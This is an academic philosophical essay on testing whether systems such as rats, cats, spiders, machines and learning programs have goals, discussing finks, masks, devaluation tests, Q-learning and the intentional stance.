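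Their objection about several interacting agents is more serious. Suppose two mice are after one piece of cheese, and each can see what the other decides. If they move at the same moment, each decision depends on the other, so the causal diagram contains a loop, which MacDermott's method does not allow. If one mouse moves first, the loop disappears, but a problem remains. When the first mouse heads away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or it may have a poor sense of smell, and the second mouse's best move depends on which. To predict the second mouse from its goal, the tester needs to know what the second mouse believes about the first, including what it thinks the first believes about it. Methods from game theory can handle small cases, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

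Kenton's procedure allows for more than one agent. It correctly finds two in a common kind of learning program, in which one part chooses actions and another predicts how much reward they will bring. However, it assumes that every agent responds in the best way to all the others. It also merges agents that share a goal, so it would count a person and a robot with the same goal as one agent.

An experimenter can avoid much of this difficulty by replacing one mouse with a mechanical one that follows a known rule. The mechanical mouse is then part of the environment, and the experimenter can apply any of the measures to the real one. Repeating the trials with mechanical mice that follow different rules, such as bluffing, wandering or running straight for the cheese, would also vary the kind of competitor. These trials would still not show how two real mice behave as each learns about the other.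 For such cases, Rajcic and Søgaard recommend simulating whole groups of agents and watching how their behaviour changes under different constraints.

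## How the test misses real goals and reports false ones

Most tests of goal-directedness depend on how often a system reaches an outcome or moves towards it. Such tests can miss a goal that the system pursues but never reaches, and they can mistake an outcome for a goal because the system reliably reaches it.

### Goals that are never reached

A missile that swerves after a decoy misses the ship, but its goal was still to hit the ship. Tugby considers such failures a more fundamental problem for behavioural theories than marbles and pendulums. He borrows Scheffler's example of a dog trapped in a cave, pawing at a door that nobody ever opens. If having a goal required reaching it, the dog would have none. But dropping that requirement brings back Scheffler's difficulty of multiple goals. If Tugby's baby son cried at night while his parents slept, he might have wanted milk or a cuddle.

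Defenders could use counterfactual success to choose between such goals. On this view, the dog was trying to get out because it would have left if the door had opened. The baby wanted milk if milk would have ended the crying and a cuddle would not have.

Varying a system's environment can reveal a goal it fails to reach when some change in the surroundings would have brought success. There may be no such change for a machine with undamped feedback, which always overshoots. Suppose a light stands still, 10° to the right of where the machine is pointing, and the machine always turns 2.2 times as far as it should. It turns 22° and ends up 12° too far to the right. It then turns back 26.4° and ends up 14.4° too far to the left, and the next error is 17.3°. Unless the machine starts pointing exactly at the light, it never settles there, however the tester arranges the room.

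Counting arrivals would make this machine look no better than one with locked wheels, even though it always turns towards the light. A machine that turned left or right at random would get 20 turns in a row right about once in a million attempts. Only the size of its turns is wrong, because a machine that turned half as far each time would be within 1° of the light after one turn.

That last conditional changes the machine rather than its surroundings, so the tester has to limit which changes are allowed. Without a limit, a boulder would count as having the goal of reaching the moon, since it would go there if someone built it into a rocket. The tester could allow changes to the size of the machine's turns but not to the rule that sets their direction.

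Other goals are impossible for anyone to achieve. Tugby mentions scientists who search for an element that does not exist, and the philosopher Douglas Ehring's example of a man who tries to accelerate a spaceship past the speed of light. These goals cause the same problem for the modal definitions as the perpetual motion machine.

A tester can still learn something by faking success. Suppose the tester rigs the ship's speedometer to read too high. If Smith shuts down the engine when the needle passes the speed of light, he was probably trying to exceed that speed. If he keeps accelerating, he may just want to go as fast as possible. The same method might work on someone trying to prove a false mathematical conjecture, if the tester shows them a flawed proof that looks correct.

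These trials show what a person would accept as success, but not that the person would succeed. Tugby suggests that impossible goals might need a separate account based on an agent's intentions, though this would make the theory less unified.

### When the test removes the goal

Counterfactuals also give the wrong result for some achievable goals. Tugby points out that philosophers found the same problem with dispositions such as fragility more than a decade after Nissen raised it about goals.

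On a simple account, a wire is live if current would flow through any conductor that touched it. In 1994 the philosopher C. B. Martin described a device that cuts the power at the instant of contact. The wire is live until something touches it, but anyone who tests it by touch will conclude that it was dead. In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), David Lewis called a disposition finkish if it "would straight away vanish if put to the test". His more everyday example is a fast circuit-breaker, which cuts the current before the wire can electrocute anyone.

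Tugby applies this to the cat at the mousehole. Suppose the cat is waiting to catch a mouse, but its owner would offer it salmon the moment one appeared. The cat much prefers salmon and would forget the mouse. So the cat would not catch a mouse if one appeared, even though it is crouching there to catch one. If someone opened the door, the dog in the cave might likewise feel the freezing air outside and decide to stay in. Nissen's person who gives up at the sight of an intimidating lock is another case.

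Lewis thought that a better conditional could deal with finks. He assumed that a disposition has a causal basis, an intrinsic property of the thing that helps to cause the response. A glass, for example, is fragile because of something about its structure. In outline, Lewis's definition says that a thing has the disposition if it has some such property *B* that would, together with the stimulus, cause the response if the thing kept *B* for long enough.

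Lewis illustrated this with a sorcerer who is fond of a glass and would make it unbreakable the moment anyone struck it. The glass would not break if struck, but it is fragile on Lewis's definition because it would break if it were struck and kept its present structure.

Tugby sets out the corresponding claim about the cat, that it would have caught a mouse if one had appeared and if the cat had kept certain psychological and physical properties until the chase was over. A cat distracted by salmon has not kept those properties, so the salmon no longer counts against the claim.

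These properties are hard to specify. Including "the goal of catching a mouse" would make the definition circular. Holding everything inside the cat fixed would be too strict, since the cat could not even tense a muscle. Lewis made the same point about glass, which could not bend or vibrate, and so could not break, if its intrinsic character stayed exactly the same. The right properties are presumably some set of states in the cat's brain that would have driven the chase, but a tester who only watches behaviour cannot identify them.

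Watching how the response begins may help. Lewis noted that a response often takes time, and that a fink can interrupt it after it has started. The cat might prick up its ears and shift its weight towards the mouse before it notices the salmon. If it does this in most trials, a tester who recorded only catches would miss good evidence.

The goal can also disappear before the trial starts. The cat may hear the tester coming with the mouse and get up to be stroked. Lewis discussed dispositions that vanish because of an earlier event that also leads to the stimulus. A defender of the simple conditional can reply that we should imagine the stimulus arriving without that event. In practice, the tester should therefore hide the preparations from the cat.

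### When something blocks success

Sometimes a system keeps its goal, but something outside it prevents success. Tugby takes an example from the dispositions debate, Alexander Bird's uranium pile, which is disposed to undergo a chain reaction above a certain mass. Boron rods prevent the reaction by absorbing radiation, apparently without changing the pile itself. Bird called such things antidotes, and other philosophers call them masks. Lewis's repair does not help here, because the pile keeps all the relevant properties and still does not react.

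A pane of glass over the mousehole would mask the cat's goal. When the mouse appears, the cat pounces and hits the glass. The cat catches nothing, even though it still has every property that would normally lead to a catch.

Tugby also describes Nissen's case of a person who tries to lift a heavy weight and would quickly pull a muscle. He groups this with the intimidating lock, but the two cases differ for a tester because the person at the lock no longer wants to open the door, while the lifter may still want to move the weight and may ask a friend for help.

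How the behaviour ends can help distinguish a lost goal from a blocked one. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama argue that goal-directed behaviour ends meaningfully: the system recognises that it has succeeded and moves on, persists in a way that is sensitive to the goal, or abandons the goal coherently. A cat that keeps scratching at the pane or looks for a way round it probably still wants the mouse, while one that turns away as soon as the salmon arrives probably doesn't. But even a determined cat will eventually leave the pane, so a tester who sees only the last minute could mistake a blocked goal (a mask) for a lost one (a fink).

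Masks are common. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people routinely protect fragile and valuable objects with packaging. A failed test is therefore weak evidence against a goal until the tester has checked whether something is masking it.

Some philosophers would avoid the problem by describing the disposition more precisely. Lewis suggested that a poison is something that kills if swallowed without its antidote. According to the encyclopedia, Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen take the same approach to masks and finks in general. They hold that a glass packed in foam is not disposed to break when struck, though it is disposed to break when struck without the foam. *Improving Bird's Antidotes* (2003) argues that Lewis's approach saves the conditional analysis from Bird's cases, unless one assumes that dispositions are intrinsic, meaning they depend only on what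 the thing itself is like.

That assumption seems plausible for many goals. Suppose two identical cats are crouching at identical mouseholes, and behind a closed door, one cat's owner is holding a plate of salmon, ready to bring it in when a mouse appears. On the Choi and Gundersen approach, only the other cat's crouching would count, without further qualification, as directed at catching a mouse. It is hard to believe that salmon the cat knows nothing about could make this difference.

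### Successes that do not come from the goal

Outside help can produce a success that has little to do with the system's own behaviour. Lewis gives an example that he credits to Daniel Nolan. A styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and someone who hates styrofoam hears it and tears the dish apart. The dish would end up broken if struck, but calling it fragile would be misleading at best. The dummy on a turntable is a similar case, because the experimenter turns it towards each grain.

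Lewis answers that fragile things break through a "direct and standard process", which does not involve an angry bystander. He did not apply this rule to every disposition. People call HIV a lethal virus even though it kills indirectly, by weakening the body's defences against other infections.

Reaching the same outcome by different routes is a mark of goal-directed behaviour, so a definition of goals cannot require a standard route. It cannot exclude all outside help either, because a baby gets milk by crying until a parent brings it.

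The tester can instead ask how the system would respond if the help changed. If the parent brings a blanket, a baby that wants milk will probably go on crying. The dummy keeps its head still whichever way the experimenter turns the table. Lewis makes a related point about Willie, a weakling who is dangerous to mess with only because he has a very big brother. The disposition that protects Willie belongs to his brother. Similarly, the skill in hitting the grain belongs to the experimenter, or perhaps to the experimenter and the dummy together.

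A test can also create the goal it appears to detect. Martin's device can work in reverse, making a dead wire live at the moment of contact. Suppose a cat dozing beside a mousehole has no interest in mice, but seeing one would arouse that interest. The cat would catch a mouse if one appeared, but its dozing there is not directed at catching anything. Lewis's definition correctly rules out this goal because *B* must include everything about the thing itself that the response requires. The sleepy cat has claws, which would help cause the catch, but it lacks the necessary interest in mice. Plugging the hole, as before, would distinguish this cat from one that is waiting for a mouse.

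### Ehring's bird

Ehring's bird of prey is a harder case because the test both misses the bird's real goal and reports a false one. The bird aims to kill its prey, but its attacks are systematically off target and usually only wound. Suppose it attacks 50 pigeons, wounds 47, kills one and misses two completely. "The bird aims to wound" then fits 94 per cent of the attacks, while "the bird aims to kill" fits 2 per cent.

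The modal definitions seem to fail in the same way. If the pigeon had been further to the left, the diving bird would have adjusted its dive and wounded it there. The dive also satisfies Sommerhoff's definition, since it matches the pigeon's position and a badly matched dive would not even have wounded the pigeon.

Tugby describes two ways of understanding the case. The bird may simply act as if its goal were to wound, or something, such as unusual shadows that confuse it, may be masking its real goal. He also argues that the bird can have the power to kill even if the interference is internal, as long as it has the right anatomy and psychology.

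The tester can look for conditions in which killing and wounding require different actions:

- **Frailer prey.** If an ordinary strike would kill the pigeon, a bird that aims to wound should strike more gently. A bird that aims to kill has no reason to.
- **Prey that is already wounded.** A bird that aims to kill should attack it. A bird that only wants the pigeon to be wounded can leave it alone.
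- **Different lighting.** If shadows are the cause, removing them should lead to more kills. A bird that aims to wound should go on wounding.

The bird's behaviour after a strike is informative too. Following the wounded pigeon and striking again suggests that wounding was not enough.

Suppose instead that the bird passed every test for wounding, sparing frail pigeons, ignoring injured ones and adjusting whenever the light changed. A modal theorist should then conclude that its goal was to wound. A philosopher who thinks that goals depend on an inner state could still insist that it was trying to kill. But Ehring described a different bird, one whose constant failure leaves open what it would do in these other conditions.

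A reliable side effect can also look like a goal, as the corner did in the cheese maze. For example, a chick pecking under an overhead lamp shades every grain it hits, so shading the grain looks like a goal until the tester moves the lamp to one side and the chick pecks grains without shading them.

Unrelated accidents can also produce a pattern of success. A loose-necked toy bird might hit grains in three places because a draught turns its head in one trial, a hidden magnet in another and the tester's sleeve in the third. A definition could exclude such cases by requiring each mechanism to respond to the error it corrects. Requiring a single mechanism across the whole range would also exclude them, but it would be too strict, because the kidneys and the muscles regulate the blood's water content separately. The tester could probably expose the accidents by putting grains in new places, where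 nothing would turn the toy's head the right way.

### Can a definition set obstacles aside?

Many missed goals would no longer be a problem for Braithwaite's definition if it applied only when nothing got in the way, and Woodfield's counterfactual version tries to achieve this. It says roughly that the behaviour would have reached the goal if no obstacles had been present in conditions that otherwise belong to the variancy. Woodfield counted the absence of something essential as an obstacle. Tugby notes that Woodfield was working out what a defender of Braithwaite could say and did not hold this kind of theory himself.

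The proviso is only as clear as the word "obstacle", and no list of obstacles could be complete. For the cat, the list would include salmon, panes of glass, barking dogs, a sudden cramp and an owner who picks the cat up, but someone could always think of another way for the hunt to fail.

Alternatively, one could define an obstacle as anything that prevents the outcome. Tugby objects that the definition of goal-directedness would then amount to the trivial truth that the outcome would occur unless something prevented it. It would also give almost any system almost any goal. The dummy, for example, would be aiming at a grain 20° to its left, since it would have hit the grain but for the "obstacle" that the grain was not straight ahead.

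Other wordings make the definition circular. A definition on which the dog would leave the cave provided its goal did not change uses the word it is supposed to explain. The phrase "in ideal conditions" is less obviously circular, but to know that freezing weather is not ideal, one must already know that the dog is trying to get out.

Stating the range of variation partly solves the problem. "The cat would catch any mouse that came out of this hole in a quiet room with no other food" is not trivial, because a slow or uninterested cat would fail. It also doesn't require a list of every possible obstacle, because it doesn't cover noisy rooms or rooms with other food. An unforeseen obstacle, such as a cramp, can still arise within the range, but requiring success in only a suitable proportion of cases allows for a few of these. Neither the stated range nor the required proportion provides a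 rule for choosing the right conditions for every system. The triviality objection is therefore a serious problem for anyone who wants to define goals in general without mentioning goals.

As Lewis remarked, one counterexample is enough to refute an analysis, but a practical test can have some errors and still be useful. The tester only has to deal with obstacles that are likely to occur in the trials.

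Exclusions can still distort the results. Discarding every failure would change the lamp-seeking machine's score from 54 out of 60 to 54 out of 54, and its dummy's from 12 out of 60 to 12 out of 12. Both would look perfect, like the rat that always turned left, and the test could no longer distinguish them.

Now suppose the tester decides beforehand to exclude trials in which the lamp flickers, and uses a light meter to identify them. The lamp flickers in ten trials, and the machine succeeds in five of these and the dummy in two. In the other 50 trials, the machine succeeds 49 times and the dummy ten times, so the scores are 98 per cent and 20 per cent. The exclusion is fair because it applies equally to the machine and the dummy and does not depend on whether either reached the lamp. It also limits the conclusion to steady lamps.

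If the tester discovers an obstacle only after the trials, they should leave the failures in the results and run new trials to check whether the obstacle caused them. For example, if a flickering lamp caused the failures, the machine should succeed more often with a steadier one. If it doesn't, the tester has to find another explanation or accept that the results count against the goal hypothesis.

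Several errors can produce similar results, so the follow-up trials in the table are often needed to tell them apart.

| Error | Telltale result | Follow-up trial |
|---|---|---|
| The system overcorrects | It never settles on the target, but its corrections are in the right direction | Reduce the size of the corrections without changing the rule for their direction |
| The goal is impossible | Effort continues, but no change in conditions brings success | Fake a sign of success and see whether the effort stops |
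| The test removes the goal | Effort begins, then stops or switches to something else | Remove the distraction and hide the preparations |
| Something blocks success | The system keeps trying or changes its method | Remove the barrier |
| An outsider produces the success | The outcome occurs although the system does not adjust | Remove the helper or change the help |
| The test creates the goal | The system succeeds but showed no interest beforehand | Make the outcome impossible and see whether the earlier behaviour changes |
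| The system consistently falls short of its goal | It reliably produces a lesser result | Find conditions in which the goal and the lesser result require different actions |
| The system reliably produces a side effect | Two outcomes always occur together | Change the surroundings so that only one of them can occur |
| Unrelated accidents produce the successes | The system succeeds only in the conditions already tested | Test new conditions within the same range |
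| The tester discards failures afterwards | The dummy also scores close to 100 per cent | Fix the exclusions in advance and repeat the trials with both systems |

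## What a passed test shows about the system

Suppose a rat reaches the food in 57 of 60 trials, wherever the tester puts the food in a maze and whichever passages the tester shuts, while a dummy that repeats one fixed route reaches it 12 times. Suppose also that the tester has checked for masks, finks and outside help. Observers who agree about what the rat did and what it will probably do tomorrow can still disagree about what it means to have the goal of reaching food, and so about how far the trials show that the rat has it.

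### A pattern of adjustment, or a power behind it

On a reductive modal account, having the goal consists only in the fact that the behaviour would adjust as required across the range. Discoveries about the rat's brain could change estimates of what the rat would do in untried conditions. But if its behaviour would still adjust as required throughout the range, nothing in its brain could show that it lacked the goal.

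Tugby suggests that the rat would adjust because it has the goal, and not the reverse. He borrows the idea from philosophers who treat dispositions as real powers that no set of conditionals can define. Salt in a dry jar has the power to dissolve even if nobody ever wets it. Similarly, a goal could be a power of a complex system, one that can be triggered in many situations and can overcome many obstacles. The cat that would have abandoned its mouse hunt to eat salmon is then no puzzle, because it had the power to catch a mouse whether or not it would have used it.

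Tugby describes three proposals for how a power can be directed at something that never happens. One compares a power to a thought, which can be about something that does not exist. Another treats the directedness as a relation between properties, such as being soluble and dissolving, which can hold even if no lump of salt ever dissolves. A third, from the philosopher Nick Kroll, treats being directed at an end as a basic state that needs no analysis.

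None of these proposals predicts a different result in the maze, so we cannot use the trials to choose between them, or between powers and the reductive account. The best argument for powers is that nobody has found a conditional that handles every fink and mask. But "the rat finds the food because it has the power to find food" seems to explain very little. Tugby allows that such a power may rest on lower-level powers of the system's parts. An account of the rat's nose, nerves and muscles would be informative, but a reductionist can accept it too. Even the salt may have a goal if a power needs only a little plasticity and persistence to count as one, and Tugby concedes that someone has to say how much it needs.

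### Implicit and explicit goals

Part of the disagreement disappears if we distinguish two senses of "goal". A system has an implicit goal if its causal organisation makes its behaviour converge on an outcome from many different conditions. It has an explicit goal if something inside it represents that outcome. A bacterium swimming towards food may have only an implicit goal, while the inventor of a perpetual motion machine has only an explicit one, since no behaviour could converge on building it. A bird that represented a dead pigeon but passed every test for wounding would have the explicit goal of killing and the implicit goal of wounding.

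Biologists and philosophers have used "goal-directed" in both senses. Okasha points out that Mayr and Nagel would have applied it to an insect that flies towards light by instinct. Researchers who study animal minds usually reserve it for behaviour that comes from states resembling beliefs and desires. Passing a test in varied environments is direct evidence of an implicit goal, but it supports an explicit one only if nothing simpler would have produced the same adjustments.

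*Portia*, a genus of tropical jumping spiders, shows how hard that condition is to meet. To reach its prey, a *Portia* spider will take a detour that puts the prey out of sight, even one that starts by leading directly away from it, and it appears to look over the ground carefully first. Okasha, drawing on a 2011 book by Barrett, reports that the spider follows a simple rule, although its behavior looks like planning. At each moment it chooses its direction by whether there are horizontal lines in its field of vision, and this takes it along the most direct route to the prey.

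A spider with this rule would keep succeeding even if a tester moved the prey and rebuilt the routes many times, as long as horizontal lines marked the usable paths. A better test of planning would add a conspicuous line that leads nowhere. A spider following the rule would set off along that line, but one that had worked out the whole route should not.

Other experiments suggest that the rule does not fully explain the spiders' behaviour. Tarsitano and Jackson (1997) found that spiders on the wrong route gave up more often than those on the correct one, although neither group could see the lure when they gave up. In *Portia's capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary*, *Portia africana* spiders saw either prey or pieces of leaf, but only at the start of a trial. A detour was always available, and some trials also had a causeway straight across the water. Spiders that had seen prey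 tended to take the causeway when there was one and the detour when there was not. Spiders that had seen leaf never took the detour.

A rule based only on what the spider can currently see does not explain why prey and leaf led to different choices after both were out of sight. Something must have carried over from the start of the trial. It might have been a plan, or only a readiness to hunt, with the lines guiding the spider's route. Okasha therefore goes too far in saying that no planning goes on, but his general point stands, because a wide range of successful detours is compatible with a very simple mechanism.

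### Making the food worthless

Dickinson proposed two tests for goals in the more demanding sense. The devaluation test makes a rat dislike its reward. The other test changes which action produces the reward. To pass it, the rat must be able to learn, for example, that food that used to come from pressing a lever now comes only from pulling a chain. Okasha reports that Dickinson thinks rats pass both tests.

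The following example of a devaluation test uses invented figures. Twenty-four rats learn to press a lever for pellets and to pull a chain for sugar water. The experimenter then takes the rats away from the lever and chain and gives twelve of them pellets followed by a drug that makes them ill, until they refuse pellets. The other twelve get the same treatment with sugar water. Finally, each rat spends ten minutes with the lever and chain, which no longer deliver anything.

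| | Average lever presses | Average chain pulls |
|---|---|---|
| Rats that now refuse pellets | 6 | 20 |
| Rats that now refuse sugar water | 21 | 5 |
| Prediction for either group if both actions are habits | About 20 | About 20 |

Withholding the food in the last stage is essential because, if pellets arrived, a rat acting from habit could discover that pressing now brought something nasty and stop for that reason. Using two groups rules out the possibility that illness just makes rats less active, since that would reduce both pressing and pulling.

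Varying the obstacles shows that the rat's movements are directed at the lever, but a rat that climbs over a barrier, squeezes through a gap or takes a longer path to the lever might still press it every time out of habit. The devaluation test shows that the rat's pressing depends on what the lever brings. It also provides some evidence about the rat's internal workings. The rats in this example became ill from pellets when the lever was absent, so they could not have learned to avoid the lever directly. If they press less, they must have stored some connection between the lever and the pellets.

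A modal theorist can treat the change in the pellets' value as one more altered condition, but Braithwaite, Sommerhoff and Boorse all held the goal fixed while the circumstances changed. Here the tester removes the goal and checks whether the behaviour stops.

The test in which a different action starts to produce the food is more controversial. Okasha thinks it is too strict, because an animal could act on something like a desire for food and a belief about where the food is without being able to learn what each of its actions causes. He prefers a vaguer standard, on which behaviour is goal-directed in this sense when it is too flexible and complex to be feasibly explained any other way. He doubts that anyone will find fully explicit behavioural criteria, because the link between an animal's representations and its behaviour is too indirect.

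### Looking for a representation

Because behaviour alone doesn't determine what the goal is, Okasha thinks goal-directed processes can form a real natural category only if they share some internal feature. His best candidate is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to cause the behaviour. The state need not be conscious. For example, a system might compare a stored value with its present condition and act to reduce the difference.

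Okasha points out that nearly everyone counts deliberate human action as goal-directed, even though people are often not persistent. They take up a goal briefly, meet an obstacle, and do something else. He infers that we count such actions as goal-directed because the person represents the goal. A modal theorist can reply that someone who gives up has stopped pursuing the goal, and that their behaviour would have adjusted while they were pursuing it. But the theorist then has to say, without relying on the notion of a goal, when the pursuit ended, which is the difficulty that finks already raised.

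Simple systems may not represent their goals. Tugby finds it hard to see how they literally could, and Okasha admits that the idea is uncertain for growth and bodily regulation. For a tadpole to represent the goal of becoming a frog, its genes would presumably have to represent the adult form, which is much more disputed than the claim that brains represent things.

Ward (2026) connects representation more closely with varied trials. On this account, we explain how a system reaches an outcome when conditions inside or outside it vary by referring to a representation that directs its behaviour. The directing state must also be separable from any particular behaviour. This suggests an experiment in which the tester finds a candidate state in the rat's brain and alters it. If the state directs behaviour in this sense, the rat should head for a different outcome and find its way round new obstacles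 to get there. If altering the state only produced a different fixed movement, the state would be more like a switch. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* likewise proposes interventions to distinguish systems that store information about a goal from those that only appear to have one.

Finding such a state may be difficult. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. They trained another program to identify, from a network's weights alone, which task the network had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded, since very different weights can implement the same goal.

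That conclusion is stronger than the result supports. A network's weights determine its answer to every input, so if the two tasks call for different answers, anyone could find out which task a network had learned by giving it some examples to sort. The weights therefore contained the information, but in a form the program could not read. For these networks, a simple behavioural test would have been more informative than examining the weights.

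Rajcic and Søgaard also cite a study of mice whose brain activity tracked how far they had progressed through a task. They interpret this to mean that the mice did not need to represent the goal explicitly to reach it. If so, a researcher who looked only for a state standing for "food" could miss what was guiding the mice.

Okasha thinks we should stop treating goal-directed processes as a natural kind if they turn out to have nothing in common internally. He notes that people see purposes from an early age, even where there are none, and that a salmon's journey and a salamander's regrowing limb may be alike mainly in the reaction they cause in us. But that would not make particular claims about goals subjective. Things that weigh more than a kilogram have little else in common, yet a scale still measures their weight. Likewise, the rat would still run to the food in new conditions, whatever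 else we classed as goal-directed.

### Whether the past matters

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that a system has a goal only if it learned to act as it does through a process that responds to what its actions lead to, including the further actions they make possible. On this view, even a perfect record of adjusting to changes in its environment would not be enough to show that a system has a goal.

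His main example is a form of reinforcement learning called Q-learning. The program keeps an estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of how much reward will eventually follow from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each action it moves the estimate in the direction of the error

$$R+\gamma\,Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

where $R$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ the new situation, $a'$ the best action there and $\gamma$ a factor that discounts later rewards. Suppose a program steers a mouse that can either eat a crumb worth 2 points, which ends the run, or open a door. Opening the door earns nothing, but the mouse can then eat cheese worth 10. All estimates start at zero, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the program corrects half of each error. The first time the mouse eats the cheese, the estimate for eating it rises to 5. The next time it opens the door, the error is 0.9 × 5, or 4.5, so the estimate for opening the door rises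 to 2.25. That already exceeds the value of the crumb. The program has come to favour an unrewarded step because of where it leads.

Suppose someone records what the finished program does in every situation and trains a second program by supervised learning, using the recorded action as the correct output for each situation. The copy opens the door whenever the original would, so it passes every test that the original passes. Butlin holds that only the original has a goal. The original opens the door because doing so led to cheese, while the copy opens it because that was the recorded answer.

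This difference affects what counts as a mistake. If the original has learned to turn the wrong way in one corner of the maze, it has failed by the standard of getting cheese, while a copy that makes the same turn has succeeded by the standard of its own training. None of the modal definitions provides such a standard, which is a reason to want something like Butlin's account for judging whether a system has malfunctioned. The copy's history makes no difference to predicting where the mouse will go.

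A tester can sometimes tell the two programs apart by changing what the actions do, as in the icy-floor experiment, and leaving the change in place. If the original is still learning, it will adapt, and the copy will not. But if the makers have switched off the original's learning, no trial can distinguish the two, and the tester would need the training records. Even then, Butlin counts the original as having a goal, because its behaviour results from the right kind of process.

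Butlin accepts the awkward consequence that an exact replica of an adult human formed by chance would not at first be an agent. He also says that his account is not meant to distinguish goal-directed from habitual behaviour in animals, so it does not compete with Dickinson's. A habit that a rat acquired through reward could serve a goal in Butlin's sense and still fail the devaluation test.

### How many goals fit the same behaviour?

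Every test so far has left some conditions untried. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) ask when an observer who knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs could describe it as acting in the best way to achieve some goal.

Their description of the system's point of view combines a belief and a goal. The belief is an imagined environment that responds to the system's actions, and the goal is an event in that environment that counts as success. The imagined environment can differ from the real one, because the system may be wrong about its surroundings. The description fits if the system's behaviour gives it the highest possible chance of succeeding at least once.

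McGregor and colleagues show that every system fits some description of this kind. The description may be trivial, for example when nothing the system does affects its chance of success. They also prove that the system's behaviour can be the single best way to achieve the goal if and only if that behaviour is deterministic, meaning that it involves no randomness.

One half of the proof constructs an environment in which any departure from the system's actual behaviour makes success impossible. Described this way, the dummy chick believes that pointing its head at 0° is the only way to succeed. The other half concerns random behaviour. Suppose a mouse turns left 70 per cent of the time. If left offers a better chance of success than right, it should always turn left. If both offer the same chance, always turning left is as good as mixing, so in neither case is mixing the only best behaviour.

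In general, many descriptions fit the same system, and they can differ greatly. A rat that always turns left may want food and believe that the food is always on the left, or it may want to reach the left-hand wall. Even an observer who has the goal right can get the belief wrong. Suppose a mouse wants to eat cheese at least once and has just eaten something that it knows was cheese with a probability of 90 per cent and wax otherwise. If the thing it ate was cheese, there is more cheese on the left, and if it was wax, the only cheese is on the right. The mouse should go right, because there is cheese on the left only if it has already eaten some. An observer who assumed that the mouse goes wherever it thinks cheese is most likely to be would wrongly conclude that it thinks cheese is more likely to be on the right.

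McGregor and colleagues call their result a no-go theorem "in a sense", because it implies that agents have no special pattern of behaviour that other systems lack. This is a serious problem for a tester who looks for any goal and any beliefs that would make sense of the behaviour. It is much less of a problem for a tester who uses the modal definitions, because that tester chooses an outcome in advance and checks whether the system would reach it in its real surroundings. The dummy misses a grain at 20°, whatever beliefs someone attributes to it. McGregor and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework does not rank the descriptions, and that it will rarely be useful to describe a real agent as believing it must do exactly what it does.

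Rajcic and Søgaard hold that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They think that several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts successfully in its own context. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, adds that the observer chooses where the system ends. She uses an example from physics in which a demon at a small door between two chambers of gas lets molecules pass only from right to left. The gas alone seems to aim at shrinking into the left chamber. If the observer counts the demon and its memory as part of the system, the system no longer seems to have a goal.

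Like the choice of range, the choice of where the system ends determines which claim is being made, but not whether it is true. Whether the gas would end up on the left has a definite answer both for the gas without the demon and for the gas with it. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a good fit does not establish that the rat contains a separate thing called a goal, but reductive modal theorists do not claim that it does.

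### Can an experiment settle what counts as an explanation?

In 1967, the physiologist Denis Noble and the philosopher Charles Taylor argued about whether explanations in terms of goals are legitimate. Taylor had defended them in a book. Noble objected that the defence seemed to need differences in behaviour with no corresponding differences in the nervous system, which he found hard to believe. Noble (2022) recalls the exchange in *Kathy Wilkes, Teleology, and the Explanation of Behaviour*.

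Taylor replied that every piece of behaviour could have a neural counterpart without the two series being equally informative. The behaviour might form an obvious pattern, such as a chick pecking wherever the grain is, while the neural events looked disordered to anyone trying to explain the pecking. Only the description of the behaviour would then provide an explanation.

Noble answered that this made the validity of teleological explanation a conceptual question, not an empirical one. The two men could agree on every $B$ and every $E$ and still disagree about whether the pattern in the $B$s explains anything. Noble still thinks the point is valid.

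It is valid for that last question, but experiments settle some of what Taylor's reply assumed. The $B$s might have shown no pattern, as with a chick that pecks at random. Later research might also find an order in the $E$s that predicts the pecking just as well. No number of trials can settle whether a pattern in behaviour is an explanation or only something that an account of the nervous system has to explain.

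### What the tester can assert

Suppose the rat that reached the food in 57 of 60 trials also stopped running when the tester made the food worthless. The table gives the strongest claim that each position allows on this evidence.

| Position | What the tester can assert | What would still be worth finding out |
|---|---|---|
| Reductive modal accounts | The rat's runs are generally directed at the food, over conditions like those tested | Whether it would also adjust in untried parts of the range |
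| Tugby | The rat probably has a power directed at reaching food, which explains why it adjusts | Which lower-level powers this one rests on |
| Okasha | The rat behaves as if it were aiming at food, and the devaluation result makes an inner representation more likely | Whether some state in its brain represents the food and helps to cause the runs |
| Butlin | The runs are what suitable learning would produce | Whether the rat in fact learned to run this way because of where its actions led |
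| Rajcic and Søgaard | A model that gives the rat this goal predicts its behaviour well in this maze | Where the model stops predicting well, for example when other rats compete for the food |
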